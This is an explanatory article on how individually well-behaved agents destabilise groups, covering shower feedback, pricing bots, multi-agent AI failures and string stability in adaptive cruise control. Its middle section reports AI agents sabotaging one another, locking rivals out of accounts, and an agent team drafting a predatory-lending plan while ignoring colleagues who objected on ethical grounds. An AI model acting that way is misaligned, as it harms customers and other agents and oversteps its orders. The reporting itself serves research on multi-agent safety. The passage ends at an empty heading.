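# Collective instability among individually well-behaved AI agents

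## What it means for well-behaved agents to be unstable together

Collective instability is the failure of a group whose members each work properly on their own. A small upset, such as one car braking or one shop running short of stock, grows as the members respond to it and to one another, and the group ends up in a jam, a glut or a crash that no member wanted. Traffic engineers know the problem from lines of cars, and economists know it from supply chains and stock markets. It matters for AI safety because, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon meet one another in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "multi-agent stability", under which anyone who deploys a group of agents should test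 how the group behaves, even if every agent has already passed as safe.

In all these cases, an *agent* is something that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Examples include a driver, a shopkeeper who checks the shelves every evening and reorders what has run low, and a program that trades shares. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes AI agents similarly, as systems that observe their surroundings, act on them partly on their own initiative, and use tools when they need them to reach a goal.

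A *language-model agent* combines a language model with software that lets it act. The model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. The software gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model writes (such as "send this email" or "order 40 crates"), adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next action. One model can drive thousands of agents at once.

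A *well-behaved agent* does what its user or owner wants and passes tests run on it alone. By this standard, a driver who obeys the speed limit, keeps a safe distance and has never hit anything is well-behaved, even if they habitually brake a little harder than the car in front. Ordinary driving tests don't look for this habit because it does no harm when only one car is on the road.

### One shower, then two

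A *disturbance* is a departure from normal operation, such as a braking car, a jump in demand, a large sale of shares or a shower that runs cold. The bather turns up the hot tap, the water warms, and the bather turns the tap back in response. This is *feedback*, in which an agent's action changes its surroundings and that change prompts its next action. Feedback is usually useful, as when a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but it is spoiled by *delay*, the time between a change and the moment when the agent's response takes effect. Hot water takes some seconds to travel through the pipe, and a bather who keeps turning the tap during those seconds gets scalded, then turns it back so far that the water runs cold.

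Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, reduces the situation to one line. Let T be the gap between the temperature of the water and the temperature that the bather wants, d the delay in seconds, and k the strength of the bather's response. Then

dT/dt = −k · T(t − d)

The water warms or cools at a rate proportional to the error the bather felt d seconds ago, in the direction that would have corrected it then. How the temperature behaves depends on the product kd. Below 1/e, about 0.37, it approaches the right value without overshooting. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, it swings between hot and cold, but the swings shrink. Above 1.57 they grow. So with a delay of five seconds, a bather who finds the water 10 degrees too cold can set it warming at up to about 3 degrees a second and still end up comfortable. If the bather reacts more strongly than that, the swings grow and the temperature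 never settles.

A bather with kd below 1.57 has *local stability*, meaning that the bather returns to normal after a disturbance if everything around them holds steady. That condition fails in *To Shower or Not to Shower* (Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues, 1994), which adds a second shower to the same limited supply of hot water. Neither bather knows about the other, yet each has to react to a temperature that both of them set, and the water becomes much harder to control. In a two-shower simulation in Morecroft's textbook *Strategic Modelling and Business Dynamics*, the bathers' well-meant adjustments make the temperature unstable, and more time at the tap does not help.

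A small extension of Budd's equation makes the reason visible. Suppose that when one bather's adjustment warms one shower, it cools the other by a fraction c of the same amount. Then

dT₁/dt = −k · T₁(t − d) + c · k · T₂(t − d)

and the second shower follows the same equation with the 1 and the 2 exchanged. Subtract one from the other, and the difference between the showers, D = T₁ − T₂, obeys

dD/dt = −(1 + c) · k · D(t − d)

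This is the equation for a single shower with a stronger response. Suppose two bathers each have kd = 1, well below 1.57 alone, and c is 0.6. The effective product is now 1.6, so the difference between the showers swings by a growing amount until the taps reach their stops. One bather scalds while the other freezes, and then they change places. Both are adjusting sensibly, but when one closes the hot tap and the other opens it, each gets the intended correction plus 60% of the other's, and the total is too large. No test of either bather alone could have revealed this, because c is a property of the plumbing.

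### What an agent passes on

Cars on a road and firms in a supply chain are arranged in a line, and one number captures most of what matters in such a line. An agent's *amplification factor*, which engineers call gain, is the size of the disturbance it passes on divided by the size of the one it received. If the car ahead slows by 10 km/h and the driver behind slows by 11 before picking up speed again, that driver's factor is 1.1. The driver is still locally stable, because the car returns to its normal speed.

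The factors multiply along a chain. If each of 20 drivers passes on 10% more than they received, the disturbance grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and a slowdown of 10 km/h at the front becomes one of 67 km/h at the back. If each passes on 10% less, the disturbance shrinks to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original size, and the same slowdown becomes a little over 1 km/h. A passenger would have trouble telling the two kinds of driver apart. With 100 drivers who each pass on 10% more, the factor would be nearly 14,000, but the growth ends when cars come to a standstill.

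The total effect on a disturbance is the product of the drivers' amplification factors, so a chain can be safe even if some of its drivers amplify. Ten drivers at 1.1 and ten at 0.9 leave about 90% of the disturbance. This calculation is simplified, because a real driver's factor depends on how quickly the disturbance comes and goes, which the exact theory of string stability takes into account. Still, a chain is easier to test than the two showers, because the amplification factor is a property of the single agent, and a tester who thinks to measure it can do so on one car.

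If the chain forms a loop, the disturbance returns to the agent that started it. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, documented a loop of two agents. The book, an out-of-print work on the development of flies, was available used from $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and both evidently left the pricing to a program. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and charged more to cover the cost of buying one if an order came in.

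Each rule makes some commercial sense and is stable on its own. If the rival's price stays fixed, the program changes its own price once and stops. Together, however, the two rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, in each daily round, an increase of about 27%. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which was the price of the more expensive copy on 18 April 2011. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. It is debatable whether a pricing program without a ceiling is well-behaved, but it had probably passed every check its owner thought of, and people tend to think of a ceiling only after something has gone wrong.

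### Three routes to collective failure

A line of cars can become unstable when a disturbance grows from one car to the next, whether the cars use human drivers or cruise control. Supply chains can become unstable in the same way, as swings in orders grow from shop to wholesaler to factory, whether people or language-model agents place the orders.

A group can also fail without any chain, when many similar agents do the same thing at once. If 10,000 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, most of the orders cancel, and the typical imbalance is about 100 shares, the square root of 10,000. If they all follow the same coin, the imbalance is 10,000 shares, although no trader has become more reckless. Such behaviour is *correlated*, and it can arise when agents share a model, a rule or a source of information. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of underlying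 models to power many AI agents, which would then share biases and weak spots. There are already signs of this. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and simulated markets with language-model traders are relevant cases, but they also involve feedback, because a wave of selling lowers the price, which can prompt more selling.

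The remaining route is overload of a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is convenient for its user, but a few thousand would leave the restaurants fully booked and half empty. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of language-model agents that draw on a common energy reserve, attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of many withdrawals, each of which may meet a real need of the agent that makes it. Unlike the other routes, overload has a threshold. Little happens while demand stays below capacity, but past that point service gets worse for everybody, as it does in job queues and computer networks.

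Real failures often combine these routes. Agents that run on the same model are likely to request the same resource at the same moment, which brings the system closer to the threshold. Language-model agents that read one another's answers can pass an error from one to the next, and if they share a model, they may also share the weakness that allowed the error.

### Group failures of other kinds

The Singapore document uses "stability" broadly, to mean resilience against any failure that arises from interaction between agents, including simple failures to coordinate. The narrower sense requires either a disturbance that grows as it passes through the group or many acceptable actions that add up to an unacceptable total. Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction. They sort failures by the agents' goals into *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; *conflict*,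 where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and *collusion*, where agents cooperate although nobody else wants them to, as in a market. They list feedback loops and correlated failures separately, as risk factors that can cause failures whatever the agents' goals are.

One of their own experiments shows how well-behaved agents can fail together without instability. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where drivers pull over to the left. When put on the same road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each had learned its rule correctly, but the two rules were incompatible from the first encounter. The failure didn't build up over time or from car to car, and a common rule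 would prevent it.

Collusion differs from instability because sellers who match one another's high prices can keep them high for as long as none of them undercuts the others. Sabotage is closer to instability. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory orders about the same piece of software, the copies attacked one another's work with growing aggression. There was feedback between the agents, but the conflict began with their orders, and an agent that locks other agents out of their accounts is no longer well-behaved.

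Teams that accept unethical tasks are harder to distinguish from unstable teams, because their members behave well when tested alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single models with teams of agents on 12 tasks and found that teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals but worse on ethics. When asked how a bank could earn more from consumer loans, a single model refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, but a team drew up a plan that began by identifying customers in low-income areas. The gap nearly closed with the newer Opus 4.5 in two of the three kinds of task, and it was mostly absent with OpenAI's GPT models.

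The cause seems to be how the teams divided the work. Agents with a narrow job, such as a financial projection, did not consider ethics, and some stopped writing to colleagues who raised objections. This is a shift in conduct, in which the team settles on a lower standard than its members keep alone. It is not amplification, in which a disturbance grows as it passes from one agent to the next. Amplification would be expected to make larger teams do worse, but across 90 sampled teams of 3 to 16 agents, size made little difference. The share of agents whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics clearly affected the ethics score.

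## Cars in a line: the string stability result

For cars in a single lane, engineers can calculate the amplification factor exactly from how one car responds to the car ahead. A line of cars has *string stability* if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car, which is a stronger requirement than local stability.

### From one car to the line

Take a line in which every car travels at the same speed with the gap it wants, and let something disturb it slightly. Three departures from the steady state matter to a car in the line: the error g in its gap, which is positive when the gap is too long; the error v in its own speed; and the error u in the speed of the car ahead. In the model that Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) use in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, the car's acceleration is

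dv/dt = a · g + b · v + c · u

The number a measures how hard the car corrects its distance, b how it responds to its own speed, and c how strongly it copies the car ahead. For small disturbances, any smooth rule based on these three quantities reduces to this form. The gap grows when the car ahead is the faster of the two:

dg/dt = u − v

To solve the two equations together, engineers write s for "the rate of change of" and treat it as an ordinary number. The second equation then gives g = (u − v)/s, and the first becomes

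s · v = a · (u − v)/s + b · v + c · u

Multiply by s, and collect v on the left and u on the right:

(s² − bs + a) · v = (cs + a) · u

The ratio of v to u is the car's response to the car ahead:

G(s) = (cs + a) / (s² − bs + a)

This fraction determines both kinds of stability. If the car ahead holds steady, u is zero, and the car's own error can only change as eˢᵗ, where s solves s² − bs + a = 0. The car is locally stable, meaning that this error dies away, if both solutions have a negative real part. This happens exactly when a > 0 and b < 0, regardless of c.

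For string stability, let the car ahead speed up and slow down in a regular rhythm of ω radians per second, so that one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. For such a rhythm s equals iω, where i is the square root of −1, and the size of G is the amplification factor A:

A² = (a² + c²ω²) / ((a − ω²)² + b²ω²)

The disturbance does not grow if the bottom of the fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiply out the bottom, subtract the top, and a² cancels:

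ω² · (ω² + b² − c² − 2a) ≥ 0

This has to hold at every rhythm. Fast rhythms pass easily because ω² is large. The slow ones are the hard ones, and with ω close to zero they pass only if

b² − c² ≥ 2a

So the car must respond more strongly to its own speed than to the speed of the car ahead, and the margin it needs grows with how strongly it corrects its distance. At ω = 0 the amplification factor is exactly 1 for any a, b and c. Every car must eventually match a permanent change of speed in full, since a car that matched only part of it would keep falling further behind or run into the car ahead.

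### A worked example

Adaptive cruise control is the system that keeps a car at a chosen distance from the car ahead. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, analyse a common form of it. The car aims for a *time gap* of T seconds, so that the distance it wants grows with its speed, plus a fixed distance for when traffic stands still. Its acceleration is k1 times the amount by which the actual gap exceeds the wanted one, plus k2 times the speed difference between the car ahead and itself. Since the wanted gap contains the car's own speed, sorting the terms gives

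a = k1,  b = −(k1 · T + k2),  c = k2

Suppose k1 and k2 are both 0.2, the time gap is 1.5 seconds, and the car responds without delay. Then a = 0.2, b = −0.5 and c = 0.2. Because a is above 0 and b is below 0, the car is locally stable, by a comfortable margin. If it starts 5 km/h too slow behind a steady leader, less than a tenth of the error is left after 10 seconds and less than a hundredth after 20.

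The line is unstable, however, because b² − c² is 0.21 and stability requires at least 0.4. The amplification factor peaks at about 1.12, for a disturbance with a period of about 21 seconds. Such a disturbance grows about 2.2 times over 7 cars and about 10 times over 20 cars, so a swing of 5 km/h at the front becomes one of 50 km/h. The table compares this car with one that is identical except for a time gap of 2.5 seconds.

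| Length of one full swing | Factor per car, T = 1.5 s | After 20 cars | Factor per car, T = 2.5 s | After 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.21 | almost nothing | 0.20 | almost nothing |
| 10 s | 0.64 | almost nothing | 0.49 | almost nothing |
| 21 s | 1.12 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 60 s | 1.03 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

A quick jab at the brakes dies out within a few cars at either setting. Only slow disturbances grow, and the driver at the front might not remember causing them.

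Putting the values of a, b and c into the condition for string stability gives, after a little algebra,

k2 · T + ½ · k1 · T² ≥ 1

which is also Shang and Wang's condition. With k1 = k2 = 0.2, the time gap has to be at least √11 − 1, or about 2.32 seconds. At 100 km/h this means keeping 64 metres instead of 42, and a lane would carry roughly a third fewer cars. It is also slightly more than the 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that, as Korbmacher and colleagues report, the international standard for these systems recommends. Production cars have different values of k1 and k2, but in road tests many of them have failed in the same way.

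A designer could instead leave the gap at 1.5 seconds and raise k2 from 0.2 to about 0.52, so that the car responds more sharply to differences in speed. In theory, this works at any time gap, though a half-second gap needs a k2 of about 1.95. But real cars respond late, and a sharper response tolerates less delay, as in the shower example. If the whole response comes d seconds late, then by the same algebra a car tuned exactly to the limit will amplify some slow disturbances once d exceeds about 0.67 seconds with the 1.5-second gap, or 0.25 seconds with the half-second gap.

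A line without string stability is still stable in the ordinary sense. In the example, a line of 20 or 200 cars eventually settles after a single disturbance. Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, distinguish string instability from what they call eventual instability, where a line that is stable when short stops settling once it has enough members. With string instability, only the size of the response grows with the length of the line. For this reason, Middleton and Braslavsky (2010), in *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control*, allow that a line of known, limited length may tolerate a little amplification. For example, three of the cars above would turn a swing of 5 km/h into one of 7 km/h.

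### Why distance and relative speed are not enough

Suppose a car measures only its distance to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds, and tries to keep a fixed distance. This design seems reasonable, since a radar measures these two quantities and a driver sees them through the windscreen. It is the worked controller with T = 0. The car responds to speed only through u − v, so b = −c and b² − c² = 0. String stability requires b² − c² to be at least 2a, but local stability requires a to be positive, so no choice of values satisfies both.

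Tuning k1 and k2 changes how strongly the line amplifies disturbances but does not stop the amplification. With k1 = k2 = 0.2 and no time gap, the amplification factor from one car to the next peaks at about 2.5. Making k2 ten times larger lowers the peak to 1.04, which is still enough to double a disturbance over 20 cars and multiply it by more than 40 over 100.

Suppose each car tries to keep a fixed distance from the car ahead, and the first car slows down by 1 metre per second and stays at the lower speed. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and its gap shrinks by, say, 2 metres. To restore the fixed distance, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while. It therefore slows down by more than 1 metre per second, and the next car has to slow down by even more. If the cars instead keep a time gap of 2 seconds, the required gap is 2 metres shorter at the lower speed, so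 the car behind is already at the right distance and doesn't have to drop below the speed of the car ahead.

Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) proved in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* that no *linear* controller can do better, even one that uses past errors or filters its measurements. A linear controller is one whose response doubles when its input doubles. The problem had been known since the 1970s, and Swaroop and Hedrick gave rigorous definitions of string stability in 1996. Later papers often credit them with the general impossibility result, but according to Seiler and colleagues, the earlier proofs each dealt with specific control laws.

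The proof uses a classical result of control theory, the Bode integral for the complementary sensitivity function. If identical cars set their own acceleration and use only the distance to the car ahead, which they try to hold constant, then the amplification factor has to satisfy

∫ ln A(ω) · dω/ω² ≥ 0

where the integral runs over all rhythms from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where the car shrinks a disturbance and positive where it enlarges one. No car can follow very fast changes, so at high ω the factor is far below 1 and the logarithm is negative. Since the total cannot be negative, the factor has to exceed 1 somewhere else. Better engineering can move the amplification to another rhythm or spread it thinly, but it can't remove it. A time gap changes the right-hand side. For the worked controller the integral comes to −πT/2, so each second of gap makes room for some shrinking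 that nothing has to balance. It only makes room, though, as the failure at 1.5 seconds shows.

Seiler and colleagues illustrated the theorem with cars whose engines and brakes lag by a tenth of a second. Their controller amplified spacing errors from one car to the next by a factor that peaked at 1.21, for swings that repeat about every 7 seconds. In a simulation, the lead car accelerated from rest to 20 metres per second over 12 seconds, with five cars following at 5-metre gaps. The largest spacing errors occurred at the back of the line. The researchers noted that with more cars, the last ones would either demand more than their engines and brakes can deliver or collide.

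### What gets around the impossibility

The impossibility theorem applies only when its assumptions hold, and researchers have spent much of the time since then dropping those assumptions one by one.

On a road, the easiest assumption to drop is that cars know only relative speeds, since a speedometer gives a car its speed over the ground. Any response to this absolute speed makes b larger in magnitude than c, as the condition b² − c² ≥ 2a requires. A time gap introduces such a response by making the desired distance depend on absolute speed. Air resistance provides one without any controller, although engineers otherwise try to reduce drag. Farnam and Sarlette, who have written several papers on the limits of string stability, point out that spacecraft and underwater vehicles may have no common reference for measuring their speed. Even on a road, this solution takes up space, which matters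 if the line was meant to pack cars closely.

Sending every car information from the leader can also make the line string stable. In the example above, Seiler and colleagues gave every car the leader's position by radio and weighted it equally with the distance to the car ahead. The peak factor dropped from 1.21 to 0.605, and disturbances at every frequency shrank along the line. Each car could respond to the leader directly, without waiting for changes to pass through all the cars between them. This requires a network that reaches the whole line, however long it grows. Stüdli and colleagues report that broadcasting the leader's speed can give string stability even if the message takes longer to reach cars further back.

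Radio contact with the car directly ahead is a much weaker remedy. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons*, considered identical cars that measure their distance and relative speed and receive the acceleration of the car ahead. These cars avoid amplification only if each one copies that acceleration exactly. The amplification factor is then 1 at every frequency, which leaves no margin for lag or error. Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller*, proved that the usual kind of car-to-car messaging cannot replace absolute speed. The messages can improve the performance of a line with a time gap, perhaps at a shorter gap, but the line still needs the gap.

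Qiu and colleagues avoid this result by dropping the assumption that all cars are alike. In their design, the strength of the response varies from car to car so that each one passes on a smaller disturbance than it receives. The response can grow more slowly along the line than in an earlier design of this kind, which needed it to grow in proportion to the car's position. But each car still has to know its position, and in a long enough line the last cars must respond very strongly. This would be awkward on a public road, where cars join and leave.

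*Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) largely rules out nonlinear controllers as a solution too, which the Bode integral does not cover. The paper uses a simple construction in which a disturbance pushes each car slightly harder than the car ahead of it. Cars in the middle of the line then all detect the same changes in the gaps in front of and behind them. If they all run the same program, they respond identically, so their responses do not correct the gaps between them. The errors keep growing until the effects of the two ends of the line reach the middle, which takes longer in a longer line.

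Suppose the hardest push on any car is 1 metre per second squared, applied at the back of the line, and each car checks the cars directly ahead and behind ten times a second. In a line of 100 cars, the gaps in the middle are wrong by about 13 centimetres by the time information about the push reaches the middle. In a line of 1,000, they are wrong by about 1.25 metres, although no car was pushed harder. The argument covers any program, including programs that use memory and messages between neighbours, provided that the cars use only relative measurements, run the same program and update it at a fixed rate.

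### Competing definitions

Papers on string stability sometimes seem to contradict one another because they use the term for different properties. All the common definitions require that the cars' response to a disturbance stay within a bound that does not depend on the length of the line. They differ in which disturbances they allow and how they measure the response.

The condition b² − c² ≥ 2a is for a strict version of string stability, in which no car may amplify a disturbance at any frequency. A looser version, which Qiu and colleagues call eventual string stability, allows cars inside the line to amplify the disturbance as long as it is no larger than at the start by the time it has passed a certain car. Passengers in the middle of the line can therefore have a rougher ride under the looser version.

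Engineers can measure the response by its peak or by its total, which is the squared error added up over time. Stüdli and colleagues reproduce an example in which the peak grows without limit as vehicles are added while the total stays bounded, because each added vehicle raises the peak but also makes the response die away faster. The peak is the measure that matters for collisions, but the total is popular because it translates directly into amplification factors, which makes the mathematics far easier.

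Stability also depends on which cars are disturbed. When each car responds equally to the car ahead and the car behind, a well-chosen controller keeps every gap error within a fixed bound if only the leader is disturbed. Seiler and colleagues showed that if any car can be disturbed, the effect grows with the length of the line. In *String Stability towards Leader thanks to Asymmetric Bidirectional Controller* (2018), Farnam and Sarlette obtained a stronger form of stability by having cars respond unequally to their two neighbours, but only for disturbances to a few cars at the front.

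Even a time gap does not satisfy every definition of string stability. The strictest common one requires the sum of all the cars' squared errors to stay in proportion to the sum of the squared disturbances. Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control*, proved that no linear controller with a time gap can meet it if its response to a constant error stays finite. The amplification factor is 1 at ω = 0, so very slow disturbances to the leader pass down the line almost undiminished, and the small errors they cause in each car add up to a sum that grows with the number of cars. An ordinary controller with a time gap can meet a definition that limits the error and the disturbance of each car separately, which Farnam and Sarlette consider the more practical requirement. They also found that a controller can meet the sum-based definition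 if it has an integral term, which makes it push harder the longer an error lasts.

Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter condition, *overdamped* string stability, in which disturbances die away along the line without oscillating. It also rules out collisions while following. In addition to the earlier conditions, it requires b² ≥ 4a and a/c + b + c ≤ 0. For the worked controller, this means a time gap of 5 seconds, or about 140 metres at 100 km/h, which is more than twice what the ordinary condition requires. Few drivers would keep such a gap, and other cars would soon move into it.

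The term "string stable" therefore means little unless its definition is given. The strongest definitions may also be too strict. Farnam and Sarlette raise this doubt about their own impossibility result, because it relies on the worst-case disturbance, a push that rises evenly from car to car along the whole line. The longer the line, the less likely such a pattern is to arise by chance. They suggest studying how a line behaves under probable disturbances, or looking for the best compromise for a line of a given length. The first suggestion has a weakness for safety engineers, since a hill or a gust of wind can disturb many cars in a regular pattern.

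### What a test of one car can reveal

As the first section noted, the amplification factor is a property of the single agent. *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou, 2025) gives a general theorem for lines of identical members in which influence runs one way. If one member's output is never larger than its input, apart from an allowance for its starting state, then a line of any length is string stable. If influence runs both ways, a similar theorem holds when the factors for the member ahead and the member behind add up to less than 1.

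But the leader's speed has to vary during the test. In a test of local stability it is constant, so u is zero and c drops out of the equations. However often and hard a tester disturbs the car, the recordings of its recovery can give precise estimates of a and b but no information about c.

For example, two cars both have k1 = 0.2. The first keeps a time gap of 2.5 seconds and has k2 = 0.2, and the second keeps 1 second and has k2 = 0.5. For both, a is 0.2 and b is −0.7, so if they start with the same errors behind a steady leader, they recover in exactly the same way. But c is 0.2 for the first car and 0.5 for the second. The first satisfies the condition for string stability, with 0.45 against the required 0.4, while the second fails it, with only 0.24. In a line of cars like the second, each car amplifies a swing with a period of about 24 seconds by 6%, which triples the swing over 20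 cars.

To tell the two apart, the tester has to vary the leader's speed and compare the variation the car passes on with the variation it receives. A useful test covers a range of rhythms, including slow ones that take minutes to measure. A tester who taps the leader's brakes every 5 seconds would measure a factor of 0.21 for the worked car with its 1.5-second gap and might conclude that it calms traffic, but the same car amplifies speed changes that repeat every 21 seconds. Other agents in a chain need the same kind of test. For example, a trial with constant demand can't show whether a program that orders stock amplifies changes in demand.

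When the cars in a line differ, their combined effect on a disturbance is the product of their factors at that disturbance's rhythm. In a line that alternates the two cars from the table, with gaps of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, the cautious car more than offsets the other when the disturbance repeats every 21 seconds, since 1.12 times 0.88 is just under 1. But when the disturbance repeats every 60 seconds, each pair enlarges it by nearly 2%. A single number for each car, such as its highest factor, would miss this, so the tester needs each car's factor at every rhythm.

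The curve describes only small disturbances, for which doubling the input doubles the response. It does not describe an emergency stop, because brakes can only decelerate a car so much and many cruise controls switch off below a certain speed. One curve per agent is also not enough in a network that is not a chain, because a disturbance can reach the same agent by several routes.

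## Cruise control on real roads

Commercial adaptive cruise control can pass every test of local stability and still make traffic worse. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* by testing seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, all widely available in the United States. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with the cruise control on. In some runs, the lead car alternated between 55 mph and either 49 or 45 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In others, it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds and then sped up again.

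Manufacturers keep their control programs secret, so the researchers fitted a model to each car's behaviour. They used the controller from the previous section's worked example, with a time gap T and response strengths k1 (for the distance) and k2 (for the speed difference), and added a delay in sensing the car ahead. The best fits had k1 between 0.015 and 0.064, k2 between 0.104 and 0.293, T between 0.72 and 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.1 to 1 second. All seven models came out string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap a driver can select.

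The cars missed the earlier condition, k2 · T + ½ · k1 · T² ≥ 1, by a wide margin. Even a car that combined the largest k1, the largest k2 and the longest time gap in the set would reach only 0.80, and delay makes things worse.

### Eight cars in a line

Since this result depends on a fitted model, Gunter and colleagues checked it with real cars. Seven full-size sedans of the same model, all at the shortest gap setting, followed a computer-controlled car at 50 mph. The lead car then slowed to 44 mph. Each sedan braked harder than the one ahead of it, and the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its cruise control works, so the system switched off and the driver took over.

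The slowdown had therefore grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average amplification factor of about 1.23 per car over seven cars. The review by Korbmacher and colleagues gives the final size as 19 mph, but according to the published paper, 19 mph was the increase.

The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 31 mph, so it made the sedan look more stable than it was. The other six car models had no such check, and the fit was worst for a hybrid that brakes much better than it accelerates. In simulated lines at the shortest gap setting, four of the six had a collision by the eighth car. Gunter and colleagues caution that the simulation leaves out automatic emergency braking, which might prevent these collisions on a real road.

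### Later tests and the case for comfort

Tests elsewhere mostly gave similar results. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, five cars from four manufacturers showed clear signs of string instability at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden, where they took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. Ten cars at the ZalaZONE track in Hungary also showed string instability, so the researchers there proposed requirements for car makers. Another team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, and lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

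The time gap makes a large difference to stability. In OpenACC, a public database of such tests, short settings were associated with instability and longer ones with stability. Gunter and colleagues found a weaker effect, with disturbances still growing at the longest setting, but more slowly. A possible reason is that their fitted values imply that a car needs a long time gap to be string stable, about 2.6 seconds even with the largest k1 and k2 in the set and no delay, and about 6.5 seconds with the smallest values.

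Korbmacher and colleagues think that manufacturers favour individual comfort and smooth driving over a quick response. They infer this from how the cars behave, but the fitted values support it. With k1 at 0.064, a car that is 5 metres too far back speeds up by only 0.32 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. The people in that car get a more comfortable ride, but people several cars behind, who may have bought the same model, have to brake harder.

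### Are people any better?

Human drivers also amplify disturbances, so string instability doesn't by itself show that cruise control is worse than a human driver. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison open. In a 2008 study, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a circular track with no bottleneck. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but small fluctuations in their driving grew into a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that travels backwards through the line.

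Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, view human drivers much more favourably. They compare a line of 25 human drivers in Hefei, China, in which disturbances died away, with a line using cruise control, in which six waves formed. Across four scenarios, the cruise-control line used roughly 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel. They attribute the difference to variability in human driving. In a separate test, 11 drivers made 109 runs behind a lead car, and above roughly 24 km/h the larger gaps they left grew faster with speed than a fixed time gap would require. The researchers argue that this extra distance absorbs a slowdown, and that irregular responses keep small errors from lining up into a wave.

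The human half of this comparison does not fit the first report of the same experiment, *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2014). Rui Jiang is an author of both papers. The experiment had 35 runs, according to *Experimental features of emissions and fuel consumption in a car-following platoon* (2023), and the evidence of damping comes from one of them, with the leader at about 39 km/h. When Jiang and colleagues pooled the runs at each speed, speed fluctuations increased from the front of the line to the back. In one case the swings at the rear exceeded 20 km/h. When the leader tried to hold a constant speed of about 15 km/h, some cars near the back stopped completely. Even the fuel comparison by Zhou and colleagues includes human runs that they describe as "strongly amplified oscillation".

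The cruise-control half is a simulation that uses settings from Gunter and colleagues. Those settings came from driving above 25 mph (40 km/h), but three of the four simulated scenarios average less than 30 km/h. In three scenarios, the simulated cars' typical acceleration or braking (the root mean square) is between 6 and 8.5 metres per second squared, which is close to a continuous emergency stop. Zhou and colleagues say that the fuel figures apply to one calibrated system and are not predictions for cruise control in general. The figures probably do not describe even that system on a real road.

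*Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) offers a better comparison because it tests people and controllers in the same cars. The experiment used six programmable cars on a straight test track. Each could keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds automatically or be driven by a person. These cars drove among ordinary cars behind a leader at constant speed. The table gives the results at 20 km/h.

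| Cars in line | Automated share of followers | Fluctuation in average speed, all human | Same, with automation on | Length of line, all human | Same, with automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 1.62 km/h | 0.42 km/h | 102 m | 133 m |
| 13 | 50% | 1.09 km/h | 1.04 km/h | 136 m | 171 m |
| 20 | 32% | 1.12 km/h | 1.10 km/h | 227 m | 261 m |

In the 10-car line, the automated cars made traffic much steadier than people did. When a half or a third of the cars were automated, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how fast the oscillations grew, though at 30 km/h the average speed of the 20-car line fluctuated half as much with automation on. Automation made the 10-car line steadier but also about 30% longer, so fewer cars could pass in an hour.

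These automated cars were not string stable either. Their k1 and k2 were both 0.3, which gives 0.79, but the condition requires 1. So a controller can fail the test for string stability and still do better than human drivers. But Zheng's cars corrected their distance several times more strongly than any of the seven production models, so the result does not show that the systems on sale also do better. In a road test by He and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues summarise, cars on commercial cruise control used 2.7 to 20.5% more energy than with human drivers.

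### Which kind of variability helps

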